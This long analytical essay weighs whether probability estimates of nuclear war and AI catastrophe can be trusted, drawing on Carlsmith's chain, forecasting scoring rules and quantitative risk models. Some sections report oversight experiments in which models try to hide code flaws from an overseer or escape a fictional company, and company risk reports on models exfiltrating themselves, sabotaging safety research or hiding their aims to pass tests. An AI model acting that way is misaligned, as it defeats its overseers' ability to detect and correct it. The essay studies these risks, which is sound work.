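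Most of this case repeats arguments from the nuclear debate. Samotsvety's forecasters differed by more than a millionfold on the risk of dying from nuclear war in London, and Baum and colleagues could not show that their list of routes to war was complete. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's three questions about confidence, and say that AI estimates do badly on two of them, the basis in evidence and the range of reasonable opinion; nuclear estimates also do badly on both.

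### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections is no reason to trust a forecaster who has no method for estimating the probability of AI extinction. They compare this to believing the same forecaster's announcement that aliens will land within a year. They also argue, as the nuclear critics did not, that even if skill did carry over from one subject to another, a forecaster's score would not reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks.

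The Brier scoring rule takes the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

In their example, forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions, and the true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1 percent. F is the better forecaster, but they estimate that it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better average score under the logarithmic score, and roughly a trillion under the Brier score.

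The numbers are so large because F and G differ only on questions whose true probability is below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total. On those questions, F's average advantage is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it shrinks to ε²/4 and ε³/3, or 0.000025 and 0.0000003 when ε is 1 percent. Chance gives each score a variance of roughly 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only when it exceeds this standard deviation, so N must exceed 0.1 divided by the square of the advantage. The required N therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. At 1 percent, it is about a hundred million for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score.

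The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, they get identical scores on every question above 1 percent, and the luck on those questions cancels. The number of questions required then grows only as 1/ε². That number falls further if the organisers ask only about rare events.

| Test | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
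|---|---|---|
| Different questions, true probabilities spread from 0 to 100% | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Same questions, same spread | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

A larger exaggeration is even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent and another who puts it at one in a million. If a forecaster habitually gave 1 percent to one-in-a-million events, the error would become evident after about three hundred forecasts, because the chance that none of three hundred 1 percent events happens is only 5 percent.

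They concede that one can quibble with the assumptions, but conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable". That is true of an overall score on ordinary questions, which is what most forecasters have, but a test designed for rare events could detect it. Such a test would have to use bank failures, floods or other events whose outcomes can be checked, and a sceptic could still doubt that skill at forecasting these carries over to AI. So their argument depends mainly on the reference class after all. Their calculation also applies equally to Samotsvety's estimate of 0.067 percent a month for a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia.

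### Reasons to expect inflated figures

Exaggerated estimates may persist if scoring can't detect them, and Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect exaggeration. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the smaller AI safety community, a high p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimated probability of AI catastrophe, has become a sign of commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. If forecasters share a bias, averaging their answers does not remove it.

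*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is a clear example of this selection. It covers people attending a 2026 summit on existential security, whose median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. A commenter on the results pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms, and do not expect human-level AI soon, were unlikely to attend. Brookings had suspected commentators on Ukraine of inflating their figures to create urgency, but the argument about AI does not require anyone to exaggerate on purpose.

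Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the penalties in forecast scoring. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad logarithmic score, and no later success can repair the average. The asymmetry also holds for less extreme errors. Saying one in a million when the truth is 1 percent worsens the score per question, on average, about eight times as much as saying 1 percent when the truth is one in a million. They infer that an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of the range.

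They say more exactly in a footnote that the scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. If someone gives equal weight to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the mean is 2.8 percent, although three of the four values are lower. A reader who takes 2.8 percent for that person's median estimate will be misled, but it is the correct figure for a bet or a decision, so the scoring rule has not introduced an error.

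None of these reasons shows how large the exaggeration is, or that it outweighs errors in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons for underestimates, which they find less persuasive, but they leave these out because the high estimates are the ones people use to justify restrictions. That choice is defensible as a way to assign the burden of proof, but it is weaker as evidence that the estimates are too high.

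The way an interviewer asks the question can matter more than any of this. titotal cites an experiment by the organisers of the 2022 tournament. When they asked members of the public for a percentage, the median chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2 percent. They then gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. At least one of the two answers must be very wrong. Experts who have thought about the question for years may be harder to sway.

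He also describes a mistake that looks like modesty. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within fifty years. He says it would be arrogant to be 99 percent confident that it won't, so he settles on a 5 percent chance that it will. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The man has treated his ignorance as evidence that the eruption is fairly likely. People who answer 50/50 about nuclear war make the same mistake to a greater degree.

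titotal does not think all the errors push estimates up. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of several stages. A candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, so the product was far too low. Marsh's calculation about double false alarms would fail in the same way if the alarms had shared causes.

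### The risk at the top of the list

Another source of inflation comes from comparing many dangers at once, and has no counterpart in the nuclear arguments. If someone estimates the probabilities of a hundred threats with large errors and ranks them, the top-ranked threat is likely to be one whose probability was overestimated. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize. titotal (2026) simulated it for extinction risks in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*. In his model, most threats have tiny true probabilities, with higher ones increasingly rare, and each estimate falls within a factor of 100 of the truth about two thirds of the time. The estimate for the top-ranked threat was typically about 60,000 times too high.

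That figure depends on titotal's assumptions. Nine in ten of the model's true risks are within a factor of ten of one another, while a third of the estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 100, so the ranking is almost pure noise. When a commenter objected to this, he widened the spread of true risks and reduced the errors, and the typical overestimate fell to a little over a hundredfold. He inferred the size of the errors from how much forecasters disagree, which is a rough guide at best. He also says the model cannot be checked against real extinctions and that his figure could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

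In one version of his model, titotal gave half the threats smaller estimation errors, as if they were better understood, and kept the true risks of both halves similar. The leading speculative threat then looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-understood one, although the well-understood one was typically four times as dangerous in reality. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is about a hundred times that from nuclear war. Under titotal's model, someone could accept both of Ord's estimates as first guesses and still conclude that nuclear war is the greater risk, if they thought the AI estimate was much less certain. The model doesn't show that nuclear war is the greater risk, because evidence about a particular threat can outweigh its place in a ranking.

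### Restricting people's freedom on a disputed number

Narayanan and Kapoor's other new argument is that it is illegitimate for a liberal state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. They argue that whoever supplied the probability used to justify the ban owes an explanation to the companies and researchers it would harm, and that hearing that a forecaster thinks the risk is 10 percent is not enough.

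Critics of nuclear estimates had little reason to argue this way. A government that thinks nuclear war is more likely may change its alert levels or treaties, but it seldom has to ban something its citizens were free to do. The closest precedent is Pelopidas and Egeland's wish that people would argue for disarmament measures on openly moral grounds instead of relying on a disputed measure of risk.

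The principle rules out less than it may appear to. It does not apply to policies that restrict nobody, such as funding research on defences. It also allows restrictions that a government can justify by describing how a disaster would happen, without giving a percentage. The principle does not cover people whom an AI company exposes to a risk that they, too, could reasonably reject. A full account of legitimacy would have to weigh their claim against the company's freedom.

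Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the numbers are not only unjustified but can also mislead officials. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Experts turn vague fears into a number, which officials then treat as a vague feeling, much as Obama did with the CIA's estimates about bin Laden.

A careful official who multiplies the probability by what is at stake faces a different danger. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern. Pascal argued in the same way that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Finite losses can also produce very large numbers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why his colleague Jacob Tsimerman wants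 mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. This figure depends on the size of the reduction, not on p(doom), and the reduction is even harder to estimate. If it were a thousand times smaller, the expected saving would be about eight thousand lives.

### Speculative risks and the false comfort of prediction

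In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that governments should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They added that a policy's effects can be uncertain in direction as well as size, since restrictions on AI might make catastrophe more likely. A reader of the 2024 essay had objected that someone who thinks the risk is unknowable can't claim this with confidence. But a person can judge that a measure raises a risk without knowing how large it is, just as Acton might judge that a hotline lowers the risk of nuclear war.

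The 2025 essay also distinguishes AI catastrophe from nuclear war. It calls a risk speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. A forecast of, say, 10 percent for nuclear war within ten years mostly reflects a future that is still open, and no measurement would resolve it. By this definition, the asteroid and catastrophe from an AI that pursues the wrong goals both count as speculative risks, but nuclear war does not.

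This tells a government where research might be useful, but it does not show which numbers are reliable. The asteroid estimate was speculative, but it was well founded because it came from measurements of an orbit. Nobody thinks the risk of nuclear war is zero, yet informed estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor use their 10 percent figure only as an illustration, and their own tests of reference class and theory would count against it.

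They went further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), writing that the social effects of AI in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if its capabilities stop improving, and warning policymakers against the "false comfort of prediction". They consider technical progress more predictable. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence soon, described the technology of 2026 very accurately but was mostly wrong about its effects on society. They also doubt that people would recognise human-level AI even after someone had built it, so it may never be clear whether forecasts of it were right. Forecasts of nuclear war do not have this problem, because people would know if one had happened.

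The guide also says that keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard. This amounts to judging one route to catastrophe unlikely, in words instead of a percentage. The critics of nuclear estimates made such judgements too. Friedman replied that the words conceal a probability but do not avoid one, and his reply also applies here.

### The dispute of September 2026

Until recently the case against these estimates had few scholarly defenders. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any academic work that develops a systematic position against the idea of existential risk from AI, and takes most of its arguments from the popular media. These arguments became much more prominent in September 2026, after an engineer resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest at the danger. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with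 him that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," according to *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026). Spread evenly over the decade, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is a little over 1 percent a year, about the rate that Gross attributes to nuclear war in the late twentieth century.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor in reply and calls the figure a hunch with a percent sign. She goes further than they do, calling such predictions meaningless because AI has never caused an extinction. This repeats the frequency argument, which would also make it hard for her to express her own confidence that the claim is "wild". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks debaters' arguments into chains of reasoning, includes a similar view from two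 speakers, who held that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. Five speakers argued that other catastrophes matter more.

Her essay also shows how easily a p(doom) loses its definition. She turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into a prediction for 2030 and lists figures from five well-known people without giving a date for any of them. Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates also lacked a clear definition.

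Other critics are more concerned with who gives the estimates. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes "10 percent" from a head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Enthoven made the same point about experience when he remarked that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks that arguing over the numbers concedes too much, because the industry has already decided what the question is and who counts as qualified to answer it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the risk as a speculative hypothesis rather than a "demonstrated probability", and as a distraction from the power of technology companies. If these critics are right about the companies' motives, people have reason to trust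 the companies' figures less, but not to conclude that the risk is low.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) defines risk as a hazard's probability multiplied by the value and vulnerability of what is exposed to it. He finds that warnings about AI are vague about the hazard and the vulnerability. If an AI helps someone to design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus. If such a virus is possible at all, people might have made it later without AI, so AI may mainly have made the extinction happen sooner. A delay could still matter a great deal if it allowed time to build defences. But estimating the risk of extinction by this route requires facts about viruses and public health, and Benthall knows of no AI researchers who have established them.

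## The case for probabilities of AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a unique event can have a probability, but want any figure that guides policy to have a justification that could persuade a sceptic. Some defenders of AI estimates reply that a number is useful even when its justification is weak. Others have tried to provide such a justification by dividing the risk into steps, as Hellman did for nuclear war.

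### What a number allows others to check

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024 that people who avoid numbers still make claims about the risk, but in words that nobody can compare or hold them to. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. Their figure reached 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. In the same weeks, one magazine wrote that Russia probably would not invade, a broadcaster's website said it would not, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Readers could not average those statements or use them to measure how far opinion had moved.

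The invasion question had a deadline and was answered within months. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can compare their estimates and track how they change, but they will not find out who was right soon enough for it to be useful. Hickman's example therefore gives more support to her claim that numbers make beliefs comparable than to her claim that they make people accountable.

She also imagines two people, a sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and someone else who puts it at 10 percent. Both would raise their estimates if someone used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, and after one would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The other person gives the attack an 80 percent chance and would move only to 10.2 percent. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance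 of the attack, times a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. This slip in an invented example helps her argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had called the risk negligible and the attack alarming.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended probabilities for unique events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), arguing that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it. Together with the betting argument, this answers critics like Shendruk, who called predictions of AI extinction meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander's argument, but it does not address their objection, which is to the lack of knowledge behind the estimates.

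### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Several readers of their essay asked why the policies should not also have to be acceptable if the risk is high. A licensing scheme may be a waste if the risk is one in a million, but rejecting it could be dangerous if the risk is 10 percent. If nobody knows the risk, there needs to be a separate reason to test policies only against a low risk, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's view that anyone who would restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof.

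The readers also objected to the claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asked by how much. Unlike a hotline between nuclear powers, restrictions on AI have opposing effects. They might slow dangerous work but also leave defenders with weaker tools. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on how large each effect is, so anyone who predicts the direction has made at least a rough estimate of the sizes.

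One reader borrowed a thought experiment in which we have reliable news that aliens will arrive in twenty years. We would prepare, even though we would have no reference class or theory to predict what they would do. This is a good argument against treating an unknown probability as a reason to do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't do that. The thought experiment also assumes that the aliens will arrive, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can know whether superintelligent AI is possible.

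Another reader objected that an estimate has to assume something about how people will respond to the danger. Astronomers can give the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody deflects the asteroid, and climate scientists can project emissions without a climate policy. AI has no such baseline, because a company that makes its product follow instructions is both improving the product and reducing the risk. If someone puts the risk at 2 percent because they expect strict regulation, an official who takes that figure as a reason not to regulate is misusing it.

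Separate estimates for separate policies avoid this problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if companies develop AI at full speed, and about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Both figures are judgements, and the paper uses them as inputs to a scenario, with 25 percent as a lower alternative to the 75. An official deciding on the cap needs the difference between the two figures, which is no easier to justify than either of them. The cap would also work only if the assessors could estimate each company's risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can.

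### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe step by step is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He estimated the probability that by 2070 such systems would seek power in ways their designers never intended, and that nearly all of humanity would permanently lose control as a result. He estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The table compares his estimates with averages from a later survey by the health economist Alex Bates, who based his questions on Carlsmith's steps with some changes.

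| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Bates's 42 respondents, no deadline | The 14 who called themselves experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | Assumed | Assumed |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 97% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 73% | 76% |
| Nobody sets the AI a catastrophic task on purpose | Not asked | 63% | 69% |
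| Some systems meet conditions in which they do great damage | 65% | 85% | 86% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87% | 91% |
| Product | 5.1% | 18.7% | 29.6% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent without publishing new probabilities for the steps. Raising the first step to 100 percent would have brought the total only to 7.9 percent, so he must have raised his probability for at least one other step. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent.

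Carlsmith argued for each of his inputs in prose and measured none of them. Still, splitting the estimate into steps helps people find where they disagree. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay multiplied five steps of his own and got about 1 percent, mainly because he gave only a 20 percent chance that efforts to make powerful AI safe would fail, and a 15 percent chance that no well-behaved AI could stop a hostile one. Someone who disagrees with his result can focus on those two estimates.

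### When each step is a range

Bates objected that a single figure for each step leaves out how unsure people are. His *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, written for an essay contest in 2022, adapts a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance of finding alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51 percent of the products were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. Bates concluded from this that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3 percent.

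The low products are so common because one low answer sharply reduces the product, and no high answer can raise it again. For example, four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent leaves that product unchanged.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the odds, which Samotsvety also used and which gives less weight to high values than the ordinary mean does. His method barely changes the ordinary mean. Suppose a chain has two steps, and for each step half the respondents answer 10 percent and half answer 90. The four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their median is 9 percent, but their mean is 25 percent, which is the product of the two average answers. In the same way, the mean of Bates's 5,000 products has to be close to 18.7 percent, and the mean is the figure to use for a bet or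 a decision. His method shows that the typical product is much lower than the mean, but it does not make the risk smaller for someone who trusts the survey.

The meaning of "low-risk world" is also unclear here. The computer samples people's opinions, so a product below 3 percent describes an imaginary respondent who combines one person's answer to the first question with another's answer to the second. If the people who gave low answers to one question also gave low answers to the others, the method misrepresents them. In the two-step example, the products would then be either 1 or 81 percent, and the mean would be 41 percent. Bates admits that his method fails when the steps are related. When he asked respondents for the whole probability directly, their average was 23.2 percent, which is consistent with such a relation but could also mean that respondents answered inconsistently.

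He claimed only modest implications for policy. He wrote that he would think very hard about donating bone marrow if a doctor told him it carried a 1.6 percent chance of death, and that most AI safety work worth funding before his essay would still be worth funding after it. He wanted funders to study the steps that separate high overall probabilities from low ones, especially whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The self-described experts also differed most from the full group on that step.

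### Long chains and missing routes

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an estimate too low. Ten steps at 80 percent each come to 11 percent, which understates the true probability if the steps tend to happen together and people judge each one alone, as Nate Silver did with Trump's nomination. In Carlsmith's chain, if companies have deployed AI that they know is hard to make safe, their safeguards are probably weak too, so the later steps should be more likely than they would seem in isolation.

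Bates tested this by merging some of the steps to leave four, and found that very low overall probabilities became rarer. He also answered the complaint that an analyst could get any result by adding absurd steps, such as the universe continuing to exist. A step that everyone considers certain multiplies the total by one, so it changes nothing. The problem arises when steps sound separate and uncertain but are parts of one another.

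A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's leaves out a person using AI to make a deadly virus, and a war in which governments use AI against one another. The fault trees for nuclear war add the rates of separate routes. A reader who disputed the 1 percent chain made a similar point about the number of companies. If twenty developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 18 percent. Developers who use the same training methods might fail together or not at all, which would make the total lower.

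Both problems make the product of a chain of probabilities too low, but they do not show that Carlsmith's 5 percent was too low, because his 40 percent estimate that safe AI would be difficult to build might be far too high. Like Hellman's figure for a crisis over Cuba, the product is a lower bound only for someone who accepts the estimate for every step.

### From test scores to damage

Since 2025 several groups have tried to tie estimates of AI risk to tests of what AI models can do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize companies for setting capability thresholds without estimating the harm that would follow. In their six-step method, analysts choose a scenario, divide it into parts, estimate the harm without AI, choose benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), estimate how a given score changes each part, and combine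 the results.

The expected yearly damage from cyberattacks is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is then $20 million a year. If AI raised every factor by 50 percent, the expected damage would be about $101 million. Errors multiply too, so analysts who estimated each factor at twice its true value would overestimate the damage sixteenfold.

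*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. The benchmark scores are measured, but Murray and colleagues rely on judgement to decide what a score means for an attacker. They collect these judgements as ranges from experts and language models, then sample from the ranges, much as analysts had done for false alarms of nuclear attack. The results can at least be corrected, because cyberattacks cause damage every year. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and none appears, the analysts know that something is wrong.

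Murray and colleagues also intend the method for loss of control, though they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. The third step is a problem for loss of control because it multiplies an earlier rate, and nobody could lose control of an AI before AI existed. Analysts can ask how much AI adds to the damage attackers did before they had it, but they have to estimate the whole risk of losing control from scratch.

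Estimates from language models also need care. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 models with 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. The models' average was 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8. The researchers' median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10 percent is right. An analyst who replaced the researchers with models would get a narrower range without learning anything about the risk.

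*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Murray et al., 2025) takes its method from older safety engineering. Assessors multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that such misuse causes harm. They then place the result in a broad band that may span a factor of ten, which suits evidence too weak to distinguish 1 percent from 3 percent. All three factors are judgements, though tests of a model can inform the first. The second assumes that a person misuses the capability, so for loss of control, assessors would have to replace it with the chance that the AI acts against its operators.

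### The Compton constant

In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI. He named it the Compton constant after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he approved the first test after calculating the odds of ignition to be "slightly less" than one in three million. Buck's article gave his limit as three in a million, which is nine times as high.

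The precedent is weaker than the name suggests. The physicists calculated whether burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it, and found that it would, but they did not calculate a probability. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later denied that there had ever been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. A figure like Compton's can only have expressed how far he trusted the physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI has no comparable theory.

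Tegmark and three of his students tried to supply part of one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one model, the Houdini, tries to defeat an overseer, the Guard. In one game the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another the Houdini plans an escape from a fictional AI company, and a third model decides whether it got out. The researchers turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

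1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points lower than the Houdini wins about 9 percent of the time.

They then asked whether a weak overseer could control a much stronger AI through a series of intermediate AIs, each overseeing the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability. One intermediate overseer would divide the gap into two stages of 200 points. Under their formula, the Guard would have a 76 percent chance of winning each stage and a 58 percent chance of winning both. With two intermediate overseers, the chance of winning all three stages falls to 56 percent, because making each stage easier no longer makes up for adding another that could fail.

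With the ratings from the real games and a 400-point general gap, oversight succeeded in 52 percent of cases in a debate game, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10 percent in the game with the hidden flaw and 9 percent in the escape game. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark concluded there was a 90 percent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

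The wins and losses are measured, although a language model judged who won the escape game, and the rest of the estimate is assumed. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that playing at escape is very different from escaping, and that the hidden flaws they used were simpler than real ones. Their results also vary so much between games that the answer depends on which game is most like the real task. Most importantly, the researchers instructed the Houdini to defeat the Guard, so their figures estimate the chance that oversight fails if an AI is trying to escape it, and leave out the chance that an AI would try. Someone who accepted the 90 percent figure would still need estimates for something like Carlsmith's earlier steps to get the probability of losing control.

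### Official and company reports

Official assessments have been more cautious than Tegmark. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but notes that researchers can increasingly measure what AI systems can do and how often they act to undermine human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. That conclusion covers only present capabilities and gives no probability for later systems.

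Individual researchers and executives give numbers more readily. Axios lists estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10 to 25 percent), and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (10 to 20 percent). Hinton added that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Anthropic's formal assessments describe risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's February 2026 report also rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as "very low". In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said the report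 did not adequately support this rating.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* raised the rating for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The reasoning has the form of a calculation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, explains that Anthropic lists eight routes to harm, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers or sabotages safety research. It then divides the risk into terms and writes each term as a product of three factors. But it rates the factors as "low" or "somewhat low", and nobody can multiply those ratings without choosing numbers for them. Three low factors make one in a thousand if "low" means 10 percent, but one in a million if it means 1 percent.

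The evidence behind the ratings includes measurements, such as test results and records of how Anthropic's staff use the models. The value of these measurements depends on a judgement that the models probably can't misbehave without being caught. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model would pass a set of tests 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 0.6 percent. If a dangerous model could hide its aims and pass 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 8.6 percent.

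*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the argument that the eight routes are enough as unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of others. Lists of routes to nuclear war have the same weakness. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, Anthropic had also become less confident in its rating for automated research, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Until someone builds harder tests, more of the assessment will have to come from judgement as models improve.

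Outsiders can check only part of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but they state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

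Evan Hubinger, who publicly put the probability of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, was one of two internal reviewers of the pilot report that called the risk "very low". The two statements are compatible because the pilot report covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, while Hubinger's figure covers any AI that any company builds in the next ten years.

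## Whether expert forecasts of catastrophe can be trusted

Every estimate of nuclear war or AI catastrophe depends partly on judgement. Hellman had to judge how often a crisis would end in nuclear use, and Anthropic has to judge how well a dangerous model could hide. Well-informed people disagree widely on these judgements, and nobody will be able to score a forecast of human extinction. Critics conclude that the numbers are worthless. Defenders reply that we can score the same people on questions that resolve sooner, and can learn something from where they disagree.

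The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to make people doubt expert predictions. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* says his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, showed that supposed experts were poor at prediction and that confident pundits were the worst. Tournaments that began in 2011 then identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, usually about geopolitics. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* that eleven nuclear experts in Tetlock's earlier surveys gave a median chance of 29 percent that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, while twenty-three non-experts gave 30 percent.

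### Twenty orders of magnitude

The Carnegie Endowment, where Acton works, measured how far such judgements differ. Its report *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day workshops held in 2024 on crises between the United States and each of North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. For each pair of countries, they read four invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. In one, North Korea fires missiles at a South Korean air base where the allies are building a store for American nuclear warheads.

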